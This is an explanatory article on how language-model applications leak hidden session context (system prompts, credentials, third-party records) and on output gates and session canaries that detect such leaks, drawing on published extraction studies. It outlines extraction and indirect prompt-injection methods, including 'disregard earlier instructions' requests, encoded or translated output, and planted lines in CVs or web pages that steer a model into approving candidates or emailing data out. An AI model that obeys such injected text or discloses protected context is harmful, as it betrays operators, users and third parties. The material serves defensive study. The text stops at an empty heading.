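# Leakage of hidden session context in language model output, and the gates that block it

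## What a session hides, and from whom

An application that uses a language model gives it a good deal of text that the user never sees. A support chat may give the model the developer's instructions, a password, notes from earlier conversations and company documents. Hidden session context leaks when some of this text appears in the model's output and reaches someone who should not see it. Developers try to catch leaks with an output gate, which checks the output before the reader sees it.

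Hidden context is any text in the model's input during a session that the application does not show to the recipient of the output. Examples in *Hidden Context Exposure Vulnerability in LLM*, a guide from SecureFlag, which trains developers in security, include the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), passages from a knowledge base and descriptions of the tools the model can call. Protected context is the part of the hidden context that the operator has marked as not for disclosure. It can be much smaller than the whole. For example, an instruction to answer politely is hidden, but the operator loses nothing if a user reads it.

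For example, a woman asks a shop's support assistant where her parcel is. The parcel is a gift and the order belongs to the friend who sent it, so the application fetches the friend's order record to answer her. The session now holds four things that the shop has marked as protected.

| Text in the session | Where it comes from | Why the shop protects it |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant's instructions | The shop's developer | They state when the assistant may offer a refund |
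| The refund code RF-7291 | The developer, who wrote it into the instructions | Anyone who enters it gets money back |
| A customer's home address | The friend's order record | It belongs to the friend, and the woman may not know it |
| The string c4f19a02be6d7735 | The application, which drew it at random for this session | It has no use except to show a leak |

### One sequence of tokens

The application builds a new input for the model on every turn of the conversation. *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (Yang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the application puts the system prompt before every user query. The application also adds stored memories, retrieved documents, any tool results, the conversation so far and the newest message. If the developer wrote a credential into the system prompt, the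 model receives it on every turn.

The application labels each piece with a role. *A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts* (2026) lists four for chat models: system for instructions and tool descriptions, user for outside input, assistant for the model's own earlier output, and tool for the results of structured calls. In that notation, the user role can also hold observations and tool results, so the label doesn't reliably identify who wrote the text. A chat template then joins the pieces into one string, with special markers around each message. The markers depend on the model, and *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) documents entirely different ones for the same role in different model families. Finally, software splits the string into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the model predicts the next token from all the earlier ones.

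Nothing in that sequence attaches a permission to RF-7291. It is a short run of tokens, and the model can copy it as easily as the woman's name.

*Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models* (Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito, 2023) defines *p* as the secret prompt and *q* as the user's query. The service returns LM(*p*, *q*), the model's continuation of both. Memories, documents and tool results become additional arguments to the function. The notation shows that the secret is an input to every answer, including answers to questions unrelated to it.

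Older software had a similar problem, SQL injection, which developers have largely solved. An attacker types a database command into a web form, and the database runs it. Developers now use parameterised queries, which fix in advance what is command and what is data, so the database can never run the visitor's text as a command. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written in December 2025 by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models offer no equivalent. A model only predicts the next token and has no separate categories for data and instructions. He thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fix this as thoroughly as parameterised queries fixed SQL injection.

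The role markers do have some influence, because providers train models to give system instructions more authority than a user's message. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested how far that influence goes. They wrapped identical passages of web text in five different role tags and trained a simple classifier to tell, from the model's internal activations, which tag enclosed a given token. Since the wording never varied, the classifier could learn only the effect of the tags. They then ran it on an ordinary conversation about gardening. Passages in the style of the model's private reasoning registered as reasoning at 85 percent with the correct tags, 83 percent with no tags, and 85 percent with the whole conversation in user tags. This test covered one conversation on one model, gpt-oss-20b, but the team found a similar pattern when they put user-style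 text into tool tags on several models. The style of a passage mattered more than its tag, which makes role tags a weak basis for keeping anything secret.

### Who ends up with the text

Whether a text is hidden depends on who receives the output. The woman's phone number is secret from a stranger but not from her. Hidden text reaches the wrong person in three situations, which differ in who gains and what the operator loses.

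A user may deliberately try to extract the hidden text. Zhang and colleagues assumed an attacker who had only the public interface, roughly 100 queries, and no knowledge of the model's workings. Such an attacker could recover most prompts, and on GPT-4 each prompt cost less than a dollar to extract.

Such a user mostly gets business logic. Yang and colleagues tested 1,200 applications on six commercial platforms and found that over 80 percent leaked. Every leaked prompt contained the application's task description and working rules, enough for a rival to rebuild it. About 5 percent revealed how the application used its tools, and nearly as many exposed material from its private documents. Credentials appeared in only 1.6 percent, or about 17 applications, but these leaks are the most worrying. The developer of a popular travel planner had written a key for Amap, a mapping service, into the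 system prompt, where anyone who extracted the prompt could take it and run up usage on the developer's account. In the shop, the corresponding secret is RF-7291.

An outsider can also attack a session without taking part in it. David C gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs. One candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to approve it, and the model may comply. This is prompt injection, in which text from a user or an outside source makes the model follow instructions its operator did not intend. Security writers call it indirect when the person who wrote the text has no direct access to the system.

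The CV's author planted a line to get an interview, but someone could also plant one to get data. Suppose the shop's assistant reads a returns page in which a marketplace seller has planted such a line. The seller can't see the chat, so he needs the assistant to send him the data some other way, such as by email. The user is a victim here too, because he could get anything in her session, including what she typed. An operator who thinks only about hiding things from users will not have marked her data as protected.

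Hidden context can also leak without an attack. When the woman asks where her parcel is, the order record is in the model's context, and the helpful reply includes the friend's home address. Yang and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both define prompt leaking as the work of an adversary, so their figures exclude this case and don't measure all leakage. The shop also has no way to make someone forget an address, whereas it can cancel a refund code in a minute and rewrite its rules by the end of the week.

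### What the gate decides

An output gate is a check outside the model that inspects what the model produces before delivery. Write *r* for the response and *P* for the protected context. The gate is then a function *g*(*r*, *P*) with four possible results:

- pass, which delivers the response as it stands;
- redact, which removes the offending passage and delivers the rest;
- replace, which substitutes another text, such as a standard apology;
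- block, which delivers nothing.

Different writers call this idea a canary check, an output filter or a leakage detector, so a search for only one of these terms will miss much of the literature.

Under this definition, the operator has to draw up *P* for a particular recipient, because an address that is harmless in a reply to one recipient may be a leak in a reply to another. The definition also lets the gate work without interpreting the conversation. In its simplest form, the gate is a string search, so a planted instruction that affects the model has no effect on it.

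A gate's performance is measured by its recall, the share of real leaks it flags, and its false positive rate, the share of harmless outputs it flags. Suppose the shop's assistant sends 1,000 replies, of which 10 contain a leak. A gate that flags 9 of those 10 has a recall of 90 percent. If it also flags 5 of the 990 harmless replies, its false positive rate is about half a percent. Residual risk is the leakage that remains possible even when the gate works as designed, and its size depends mostly on the form a disclosure takes.

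Verbatim disclosure is output that contains protected text character for character, as when the assistant prints RF-7291. Transformed disclosure changes the wording or encoding of protected content but still lets a reader recover it, as when the assistant gives the shop's instructions in Finnish. Divided disclosure releases protected content in pieces over several responses or requests. Statistical leakage occurs when ordinary output depends on a secret that it never states. For example, if the assistant grants refunds up to a certain sum and refuses them above it, a user can find the limit by making enough ordinary requests.

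Verbatim disclosure is harder to distinguish from transformed disclosure in practice than in theory. Zhang and colleagues first counted an extraction as successful only if every sentence of the prompt occurred exactly in the attacker's guess. Because a changed capital letter or an extra space could fail that test, they added a second, which required at least 90 percent of the prompt's tokens to appear in the guess in the right order. For GPT-4, the success rate on one of their three test sets was 70 percent under the first test and 76 percent under the second, but on another it was 52 and 88 percent. Neither test would detect a translation, and when the team turned to commercial chatbots, it obtained prompts in other languages and translated them back into English.

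### Two kinds of canary

The string c4f19a02be6d7735 is a session canary, a random string with no function that the application places in the hidden context of one session to detect leaks. Nobody would write those sixteen characters by chance, so if a gate finds them in a reply, hidden text has almost certainly leaked. A honeytoken is a canary that looks like a real credential. The shop might plant a second refund code that its checkout refuses, and raise an alarm if anyone tries to use it.

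Researchers also use the word canary for an invented record placed in training data, and the two uses are easy to confuse. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, a paper from OpenAI, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) insert records that contain a known secret, such as an email whose sender has a four-digit code, train the model, and then test whether it has memorised the code. Often the model does not print the code, so they use a finer measure called exposure. They rank all 10,000 possible codes by the probability the model assigns to each, and compute the exposure of the true code as log₂(10,000) − log₂(rank). A code in first place scores about 13.3 and a code in last place scores zero.

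A session canary needs no such arithmetic, because the test only checks whether the string appears in the output. It also tests copying from the input, which is a different ability from recalling training data. Schwarzschild and colleagues found that a model could reproduce a secret in its input but fail to recall it once they removed it, even after many repetitions in training. A model that passes a memorisation audit may therefore still recite its system prompt to a user who asks for it.

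### The early record

The study of these leaks began in November 2022, when Perez and Ribeiro (2022), in *Ignore Previous Prompt*, distinguished two attacks a hostile user might make on an application. Goal hijacking makes the model print what the attacker wants, and prompt leaking makes it print its own instructions. They tried both on GPT-3 with 35 application prompts from OpenAI's examples page. Hijacking succeeded 58.6 percent of the time when the target text was a hateful sentence and 70 percent when it was a harmless one, while their best attempt at leaking succeeded 23.6 percent of the time. The test was small and the model is long out of date, so the success rates are less relevant now than the distinction between the two attacks.

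Perez and Ribeiro also proposed an early output gate. According to *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (2023), they suggested that developers monitor the model's output for the system prompt and block it. The survey already raises the main objection to output gates, which is that they would probably not be enough because a user can ask the model to encode its answer in a form that the filter misses and the user can decode.

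OWASP, a foundation that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, raised a more basic objection. Its *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* advises developers not to treat the system prompt as a secret, because attackers will work out most of its rules anyway by using the application and watching how it responds. When a leaked prompt does real damage, OWASP blames the developer for storing a password there or relying on the model to decide what each user is allowed to do. In one of its examples, a bank's chatbot has a daily transaction limit of $5,000 in its prompt. If knowing the limit helps a customer exceed it, the bank was relying on the model for a check that belonged in its payment system.

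This is sound security advice, but it does not cover everything an operator might want to protect. Yang and colleagues call system prompts a critical form of intellectual property, and a rival can copy a valuable one without breaking into anything. The advice also doesn't settle what to do about the friend's address. The session doesn't need RF-7291, so the shop should remove it. But the address came with the record that answers the woman's question, and it will be in the session unless the application trims the record first. OWASP itself prefers a gate, in the form of an independent system that inspects the output, to an instruction in the prompt, because training a model not to reveal its prompt does not guarantee that it won't.

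OWASP (2026) replaced the 2025 entry in the edition it published on 3 August and renamed the category Hidden Context Exposure. According to the security company Invicti, the category now covers any hidden operational context. SecureFlag rates the severity of a leak in this category by what the context contained. A leak is informational if the context held no secrets or security rules, and critical if it held credentials or if the application relied on secrecy to control access.

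## How hidden text gets into a response

A model that can use hidden text can also print it. Suppose the shop wants its assistant to give the refund code to customers whose parcels never arrived. The model then has to copy RF-7291 exactly from its instructions, and it uses the same ability when a stranger gets it to print the code. The shop can instruct the model to give the code only to those customers, but it can't remove the ability to copy it without losing the feature.

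Das, Amini and Wu (2025), in *System Prompt Extraction Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, write the process as a formula. If *s* is the system prompt, *q* the user's query and *r* the response, then

P(*r* | *s*, *q*) = ∏ₜ P(*r*ₜ | *s*, *q*, *r*₁ … *r*ₜ₋₁).

The probability of the whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. An instruction in *s* such as "never reveal the refund code" can lower the probability that the next token begins the code, but a cleverly worded request in *q* can raise it again. Once the model has printed "RF-", its own output makes "7291" a likely continuation. The formula doesn't force any of these probabilities to zero. A database with an access rule, by contrast, checks the user's permissions before it reads the record, so someone without permission gets nothing however they word the request.

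Liang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Why Are My Prompts Leaked?*, looked for signs of prompt copying inside the model. A language model draws on earlier tokens through attention heads, each of which gives a weight to every earlier token. If a model is reciting its prompt, some head should put its weight on the matching place in the prompt and move forward one token at a time. The team scored every head for this pattern in three successful extractions and three failed ones. In the failures, every head after the first two layers scored close to zero. In the successes, a few heads scored clearly higher, and in two of the three it was the same head. Six cases is a very small sample, and the difference appeared only after the team adjusted each score for the head's total attention between prompt and copy. Still, we would expect this pattern if leaking is ordinary copying.

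Liang and colleagues also found that extraction rates rose with model size in Pythia, a family of models from 70 million to 12 billion parameters trained on the same text. Pythia models have no special training to follow instructions, so the trend probably reflects their ability to copy text more than differences in how often they refuse. A model with this ability can also copy a secret into a tool call, which sends it outside the application without showing it in the chat.

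### Telling the model to keep quiet

Many developers tell the model not to reveal its prompt. Yang and colleagues measured how often that fails in 1,200 applications, 200 from each of six platforms: OpenAI's GPT Store, Quora's Poe, ByteDance's Coze, Alibaba's Tongyi, Baidu's AgentBuilder and Tencent's Yuanqi. They collected extraction queries from open-source security communities and sent each query to each application ten times. In all, 1,064 applications leaked their prompts, with leak rates ranging from 81.0 percent on the best platform to 93.5 percent on the worst.

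The researchers did not have the real prompts, so they checked suspected leaks with the developer when they could. Otherwise, they counted a leak only if the same content appeared in at least seven of the ten replies to a query and two researchers confirmed it separately. This method could count a false leak, since a model might invent the same plausible prompt ten times. It also excluded a real leak that appeared in only three of the ten replies, although an attacker needs it only once.

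About 52 percent of the 1,064 leaking applications, or roughly 553, had an instruction not to disclose the prompt. We can't tell from this alone how much such instructions help, because the researchers could not read the prompts of the 136 applications that kept them secret. But even if all 136 had such an instruction, it would have failed in about 553 of 689 cases, so the failure rate was at least about 80 percent.

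Of the leaking applications, 1.6 percent exposed access secrets, including keys, private service addresses and system identifiers. Another 2.9 percent revealed the developer's personal details, such as a phone number or home address. On one platform, a few prompts also contained the platform's rules for resisting attacks, which would help an attacker plan further attacks. Alibaba and Baidu classed the reported leaks as medium-severity vulnerabilities. OpenAI states in its public policy that such problems don't suit a bug bounty programme because they are not separate bugs that can be fixed directly.

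Das and colleagues got much better results from instructions, at least on some models. They tested three types of extraction query on five models and three collections of system prompts, first without a defence and then with a safety instruction added to the prompt.

| Model | Extraction success, no defence | Extraction success, with instruction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 46–99% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 29–80% | 0% |
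| Llama-3 (8B) | 67–99% | 0–17% |
| Falcon-3 (7B) | 54–95% | 1–79% |
| Gemma-2 (9B) | 68–89% | 65–75% |

The ranges cover the queries and prompt collections. On Falcon-3, the instruction worked almost perfectly for one collection and hardly at all for another, so a developer who tests it on a single prompt learns little about how well it will work on another.

The zeros for GPT-4 are compatible with the 80 percent failure rate on commercial platforms because the two studies measured different things. Das and colleagues counted an extraction as successful only if the output was at least 0.9 similar to the entire system prompt on a standard measure of meaning, so a reply that revealed only RF-7291 would have counted as a failed attack. They also tested the instruction against three fixed types of query, whereas Yang and colleagues used a varied collection that attackers had shared with one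 another. The zeros therefore mean that three known kinds of request did not recover nearly the whole prompt. The precise figures for the instruction deserve some caution, because all three types of query have exactly the same success rate for each model and collection, which separate tests would be very unlikely to produce.

In 2024, Liang and colleagues tried to improve the wording of such defences and reported that the extraction rate fell by almost 71 percent. That is a large improvement for a few lines of text, but it is less reassuring for a shop whose attacker can ask again.

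### Long prompts and random strings

Liang and colleagues found that longer prompts were harder to recover in full from Llama-2-7B, presumably because each extra sentence is another chance for a mistake. Short fragments, however, became easier to get. For prompts averaging 663 tokens, attackers recovered some run of twelve tokens in nearly every case. A longer prompt contains more such runs, so at least one is more likely to leak. This matters to the shop because a refund code is a short fragment, and an attacker who gets it doesn't need the rest of the prompt.

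The results of Das and colleagues are less consistent. On Llama-3, one of their query types extracted 99 percent of the short prompts in one collection and 93 percent of the long prompts, a small difference in the expected direction. On GPT-4.1, the same query type extracted 80 percent of the long prompts, compared with 68 and 30 percent of the prompts in the two short-prompt collections. The collections also differ in subject and style, so length may not be the reason. A developer should not rely on prompt length for protection.

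Liang and colleagues also suspected that models leak familiar text more readily. They measured familiarity by perplexity, which is low when the model can easily predict each next token. Low-perplexity prompts tended to leak more, though on the smaller of two models many familiar prompts hardly leaked at all.

Another of their experiments complicates this explanation. They compared ordinary written instructions with descriptions of software functions in JSON, a structured data format, at similar lengths. The JSON contained web addresses and generated keys, which are hard for any model to predict. Yet attackers could recover some of these prompts exactly at lengths where they almost never recovered the written instructions exactly. Liang and colleagues call the result counterintuitive. Perhaps models tend to reword prose slightly when they recite it, while a key has only one form. Whatever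 the reason, looking random does not protect a string like RF-7291 from leaking.

### Attention drift

Yang and colleagues tried to explain why an extraction query can succeed despite a defensive instruction. They used three open models, Llama-2-7B-chat, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, because the analysis requires access to a model's internal calculations. For each model, they combined 10 system prompts, 100 defensive instructions and 200 extraction queries, giving 200,000 trials. GPT-4.1 judged whether each trial ended in a leak or a refusal.

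They then calculated a defence attention ratio:

DAR = *A*_def / (*A*_def + *A*_adv)

Here *A*_def is the average attention from the output tokens to each token of the defensive instruction, and *A*_adv is the same average for the attacker's query. A ratio of 0.5 means equal attention. If each instruction token receives 0.001 of the attention and each query token 0.004, the ratio is 0.2. In all three models, successful attacks tended to have lower ratios than failed ones. Yang and colleagues call this attention drift, although the difference was already present at the first output token.

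To find where the difference arises, the team followed the calculation of attention through four steps:

1. The model holds a vector, the hidden state *h*ᵢ, for each input token.
2. It multiplies the hidden state by a fixed matrix to get a second vector, the key *k*ᵢ.
3. It compares each key with a vector *q* that represents what it needs for the next token. The result is a score, or logit, ℓᵢ = *q*·*k*ᵢ / √*d*, where *d* is the length of the key. The score is higher when the two vectors point in similar directions.
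4. The softmax function turns the scores into attention weights that add up to one: *a*ᵢ = exp(ℓᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ).

At each step, the team computed (*X*_adv − *X*_def) / (*X*_adv + *X*_def), where *X* is the average size of the quantity measured at that step. A positive value means the average was larger for the attacker's tokens. The value was near zero for the hidden states and slightly positive for the keys. The first clear gap appeared in the logits, and it grew sharply after the softmax.

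Before the softmax, the attacker's tokens have only a small advantage over the instruction's. In successful attacks on Llama-2, 1.54 percent of the attacker's tokens had a logit of zero or more, compared with 1.39 percent of the instruction's tokens. The logits in this range averaged 0.335 for the attacker and 0.242 for the instruction. Yang and colleagues think the attacker has this advantage because the model is answering the latest message, so *q* lines up best with that message's words.

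The softmax is exponential, so it amplifies the gap. A token whose logit is higher by 1 gets about 2.7 times the weight, and one whose logit is higher by 3 gets about 20 times, so a few high-scoring tokens can get most of the attention. The difference of 0.093 between the averages multiplies a token's weight by only about 1.1. If the rise is as sharp as the team reports, most of it must come from tokens far from the average.

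The team sets aside tokens with negative logits because it considers their weights negligible after the softmax. This holds only if the negative logits lie far below the positive ones, because the softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the weights unchanged, so a logit's sign alone doesn't determine whether its weight is negligible.

It is also hard to tell from these measurements whether low attention to the instruction causes leaks. The trials that leaked used different wording from the trials that did not, and the wording could have changed both the attention and the outcome. Or a model might attend more to the instruction because it is already about to refuse, since the instruction may contain the words of the refusal. Yang and colleagues measured the ratio in the last layer, and the earlier layers may have largely determined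 the answer by then. Their evidence shows that low attention to the instruction accompanies leaks in three fairly small models. This makes low attention a plausible cause, which is a weaker claim than theirs that it is a root cause. They also could not inspect most of the models behind the commercial applications, so they have not shown that the same thing happens there.

### AREA

A stronger test would change the attention and see whether the leaks stop. Yang and colleagues came close to this with a defence they call Attention Re-Anchoring, or AREA. It uses a soft prompt, a block of trained vectors that stands in the model's input where ordinary tokens would go but does not correspond to any words. The application inserts it immediately after the defensive instruction and before the user's query. The model itself stays unchanged, and training adjusts only the soft prompt, with three goals:

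- On ordinary questions, the first output token should give more attention to the defensive instruction than to the user's query.
- On extraction queries, the model should print a fixed refusal that the instruction specifies.
- On ordinary questions, the output should stay close to what the model would have written without the defence.

Training took about nine minutes for each system prompt on one high-end graphics processor, with 200 ordinary questions and 20 extraction queries. The team tested AREA on LeakBench, its own benchmark of 50 real-world system prompts. A language model scored leakage and the quality of ordinary answers, both from 1 to 10.

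| Model | Leakage, instruction only | Leakage, AREA | Answer quality, instruction only | Answer quality, AREA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 4.73 | 1.57 | 7.29 | 6.53 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 6.14 | 1.40 | 7.64 | 7.13 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 5.76 | 2.06 | 6.64 | 6.27 |

Leakage fell close to the bottom of the scale, with a modest loss in quality. Two earlier soft-prompt methods leaked slightly less but gave much worse answers. The results support the attention explanation but don't prove it. The second training goal directly rewards the refusal, so AREA might have worked mainly by teaching the model to refuse.

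The team also tested AREA against attackers who knew how it worked. Queries that asked for the prompt in encoded form failed, with a leakage score of 1.00. The hardest test was an automated attack that repeatedly rewrote its queries, while the researchers selected the best attempts by comparing the outputs with the real prompt. A real attacker can't make that comparison, so the test gives an upper limit for this kind of attack. After 90 rounds, the similarity in meaning between output and prompt had risen to about 0.67, roughly the level for an undefended model in the team's simpler tests. Most of these outputs were paraphrases or summaries, which a string search would miss, so the simplest kind of output gate would not make up for this weakness. Rebalancing the training goals restored some of the protection.

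The shop probably could not install AREA itself. Inserting the soft prompt, a set of trained vectors, requires access to the model's input below the level of text, which a company that rents a model over the internet does not usually have. The team designed AREA for the platform operator. When the team built three test agents in a framework that accepts only text, it had to convert the soft prompt into ordinary tokens. AREA still reduced leakage in those agents, and they worked about as well as before.

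AREA would not protect the friend's address either. The woman's question about her parcel is an ordinary one, and the third goal trains the model to answer ordinary questions as it did before. If the model would have included the address without AREA, it will probably still include it.

### Prompts from the leading chatbots

In May 2026, the press reported that Ásgeir Thor Johnson, an AI hobbyist from Iceland, had extracted the hidden instructions of the most popular chatbots (in.gr, *«Οδηγίες συστήματος»*, in Greek). The prompts he collected ran from 2,300 to 27,000 words per chatbot, and most of the rules concerned personality or company policy. One barred Anthropic's Claude from ever reproducing song lyrics. The story came from *See the hidden rules behind AI*, an article by Kevin Schaul in the Washington Post, according to *Understanding the secret commands behind AI* (2026) from the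 German research centre RC Trust. Anna Neumann, a doctoral researcher at the centre, spoke to the Post.

The most quoted rule bars Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant, from mentioning goblins, raccoons, pigeons and other creatures unless they are clearly relevant. According to tportal's Croatian report *Zašto je OpenAI-jev agent dobio zabranu pričanja o mitološkim bićima i životinjama?*, OpenAI had itself published the file containing the rule on the code-sharing site GitHub, so the rule is not evidence of a leak.

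Some AI companies publish their system prompts, so the Greek report's statement that they do not is too broad. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found that xAI regularly released the full prompts of its Grok chatbots and that Anthropic shared prompts for several Claude models, though without some tool descriptions. It found no such openness at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta for their most advanced systems.

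Even an unpublished prompt may not be well guarded. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, obtained the prompt for ChatGPT's study mode in 2025 and remarked that OpenAI mostly did not seem to be trying to prevent this. He was convinced the text was genuine because several approaches produced the same result. Yang and colleagues relied on the same kind of evidence when they could not reach a developer.

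Johnson's collection is therefore weaker evidence about defences than the 1,200 applications, because some of the companies may not have tried to stop him. If a prompt of 27,000 words really came out complete, the collection does suggest that length is a weak obstacle. Outsiders can check whether a prompt is complete only where the company has published its own version. The archive has kept up with new releases. Beam's *asgeirtj/system_prompts_leaks*, a profile of the archive on a site that tracks software projects, lists prompts for GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

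## Planting and checking session canaries

A session canary, such as the shop's c4f19a02be6d7735, is a cheap way to notice a leak that the model's instructions failed to prevent. The application plants and checks it in six steps:

1. Draw a new random string when the session starts.
2. Place it in the protected context.
3. Store a copy outside the model, with a note of the session it belongs to.
4. Search every output for the string before delivery, including any tool call.
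5. If the string appears, stop the output and raise an alert.
6. Discard the string when the session ends, and never issue it again.

The canary string must come from a generator that an attacker can't predict. pytector, a Python library with a canary feature, uses Python's generator for passwords and security keys. The gate needs its own copy of the string. Otherwise it would have to ask the model whether it had leaked anything, and an attacker who controls the model's answers would control that answer too.

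The search is harder when the application shows a reply while the model is still writing it, because part of the canary may reach the user's screen before the rest is generated. *Detecting RAG Extraction Attack via Dual-Path Runtime Integrity Game* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with CanaryRAG, a defence for applications that retrieve documents. Its gate cuts the output into buffers, each at least as long as the canary. It holds back each buffer until the next one is complete, searches the two together, and releases the first only if the search finds nothing. With a 10-token canary and 12-token buffers, the canary must end in the buffer where it starts or in the next one, so the search can't miss it because of a split between buffers. CanaryRAG compares tokens, but the same characters can form different tokens depending on the text around them, so it is safer to turn the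 tokens back into text before searching.

Discarding the string at the end of the session stops the gate from looking for it, but the operator may still want to keep a record. FINOS's *Data Leakage Prevention and Detection*, guidance from a foundation for open-source software in finance, recommends looking for canaries in external logs and internet forums as well as in the model's responses. A string found on a forum months later is useful only if the operator can still look up which session had it.

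### A new string for every session

When each session has its own string, that lookup identifies one conversation, and the shop can read what the user asked and what the model had in its context. With a shared string, the shop would learn only that something had leaked at some point.

If the shop reuses a string across sessions, an attacker who extracts the prompt once can tell the model to leave that string out in his next session. If he is sending the data out through a tool call, he can have the model delete the string first. Either way, the gate finds no match. If the string changes every session, the one he saw earlier won't match the new one.

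Providers may save work by caching their calculations for the opening of a prompt and reusing them when another prompt starts the same way. A fresh string in the first line prevents this reuse. The shop can avoid most of this problem by placing the string after the fixed instructions. FINOS advises firms to ask about such caches because they could leak data.

The operator also has to decide which strings the gate searches for. Anulum's *Canary facts* describes a guard that keeps separate canaries for each tenant (each customer organisation on a shared system). A search for one tenant's strings never matches another's, so a match points to a single tenant. But a gate that searches only for the current session's string will miss text from another session, which a faulty cache might produce. To catch that, the gate has to search for every string in use, which makes accidental matches more likely.

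### Accidental matches

A hexadecimal string uses sixteen characters, the digits 0 to 9 and the letters a to f, so there are 16^*L* possible strings of length *L*. Suppose a reply has *n* positions where such a string could start. If the model wrote the reply without using the canary, the chance of a match at any one position is 1 in 16^*L*, and the chance of a match anywhere in the reply is at most

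P(accidental match) ≤ *n* / 16^*L*.

The formula holds even though replies are far from random, because the canary is random. The table uses *n* = 1,000, which is a reply of roughly 150 to 200 words.

| Characters | Possible strings | Chance of a match, one string in use | Chance of a match, 10,000 strings in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 65,536 | 1.5% | Almost certain |
| 8 | 4.3 billion | 2 in 10 million | 0.2% |
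| 16 | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 5 in 10¹⁷ | 5 in 10¹³ |

If the shop sent a million such replies a day and checked each for its own session's string, an eight-character string would produce a false alarm about every four days, and a sixteen-character string about every 50 million years. Eight characters are enough for a small application that checks each reply for only one string, but a gate that searches for thousands of strings needs more.

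Xie and colleagues measured false positive rates of 0.08 to 0.15 percent for CanaryRAG as a whole, using ordinary questions on three document collections. Coincidence is very unlikely to explain rates that high. The false alarms could have come from a model copying a canary into an ordinary answer, or from a second check that CanaryRAG runs alongside the search, and a longer string would not prevent either.

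### Vigil and Rebuff

The scheme depends on the model copying the canary whenever it copies the surrounding text. The open-source tools Vigil and Rebuff were built on this assumption, but a test on one model showed it to be badly wrong.

*Vigil* scans prompts and responses, and its canary has 16 characters by default. It also offers a reversed check. The application tells the model to include the canary in every reply, so a reply without it suggests that somebody has hijacked the model. Pienaar and Anver, in *Rebuff*, put an eight-character canary in front of the application's prompt and describe it as a word that should never appear in the output. The developers of both tools labelled them alpha software. According to AppSecSanta, a site that reviews security tools, Rebuff's repository has been archived since May 2025 and nobody actively maintains it.

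In *Enhancing Security in LLM Applications*, Gakh and Bahsi (2025) tested both canaries on a document assistant that ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo. They used five kinds of extraction request: plain requests for the instructions, requests to disregard earlier instructions, requests that dictated an agreeable opening to the reply, requests padded with repeated characters, and requests with letters swapped for look-alikes. Combinations of these brought the total to 11 classes. For each class, they kept 1,000 requests that had reliably extracted the assistant's instructions, so a perfect check would have caught all 11,000. They added 1,000 harmless requests to measure false alarms.

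| Canary check | Where the string stood | Recall across the 11 classes |
|---|---|---|
| Vigil, default | Before the instructions | 0% |
| Vigil, modified | Between two sentences of the instructions | 0% |
| Rebuff, default | Before the instructions | 0–1% |
| Rebuff, modified | In an added line at the end that explains the string | 41–94% |

The default checks missed nearly every leak because the model printed its instructions without the canary. Gakh and Bahsi think the model left the canary out when an attacker asked for its "system instructions" or "initial prompt" because it didn't regard a stray string as part of them. The example in Pienaar and Anver's announcement doesn't show this problem because the user asks for the canary itself.

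Models can copy a canary when someone tries to extract it. In *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026) put a random 16-character code in the system prompt of 363 models and told each model to protect it. An AI agent guided by a human researcher got 296 of the models to print the code exactly. But that agent was trying to get the code, and an attacker who only wants a shop's refund rules has no reason to, so the model may leak the rules without the canary.

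Vigil's canary may have had a further problem. The tool encloses the string in punctuation, and after some manual experiments Gakh and Bahsi concluded that the model treated this punctuation as marking a comment it could skip. That would explain why moving the string into the middle of the instructions didn't help. The explanation is less convincing when Rebuff is considered too, because Rebuff's punctuation looks more like HTML comment marks than Vigil's does, yet Gakh and Bahsi suppose that the model did not treat it as marking a comment.

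They fixed this by adding a line to the end of the system prompt that called the string a secret and told the model to include it only if someone asked for the instructions. Average recall rose from under 1 percent to 72 percent. Recall was lowest on plain requests, at 41 percent, and on requests with look-alike letters, at 42 percent. It was at least 77 percent for every class that combined several techniques, so the more elaborate attacks were easier to detect. pytector instead tells the model never to repeat the canary. If the model obeys, it will leave the canary out of a leak, and the gate will miss the leak.

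The repaired canary also causes false alarms, flagging between 6 and 16 of the study's 1,000 harmless requests, a false positive rate of 0.6 to 1.6 percent. The lower bound comes from Rebuff, which raises an alarm if any of its four checks does. With the repaired canary, it flagged 34 harmless requests. Its other three checks flagged 0, 7 and 21, or at most 28 together, so the canary must have flagged at least 6. The upper bound comes from a mixture of checks from both tools that Gakh and Bahsi also tried. It included the repaired canary and flagged 16 harmless requests, so the canary flagged at most 16. These false alarms plausibly result from telling a model about a secret and when to reveal it.

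The complete tools did much better than their canaries alone. Vigil caught 83.8 percent of the attacks with no false alarms, and the repaired Rebuff caught 98.1 percent with a false positive rate of 3.4 percent. LLM Guard caught 99.9 percent but flagged 12.7 percent of the harmless requests. The mixture matched Rebuff's recall with a false positive rate of 1.6 percent. Most of this success came from scanners that inspect the user's request before the model answers, and Vigil's canary contributed nothing to its result. One of Rebuff's scanners asks a second language model to rate each request. Gakh and Bahsi found that an attacker could make that model rate a harmless text instead of the real request, a manipulation that doesn't work on a string search.

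All the canary results come from GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is now very old. When the researchers sent the same 11,000 requests to two newer models, about 2 percent worked on GPT-4o and 19 percent on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A current model might also be more or less likely to include the canary when it leaks its instructions. An operator can measure this by planting a canary, running known extraction requests against its own application, and counting how often the instructions come out without the canary.

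### Where to put the string

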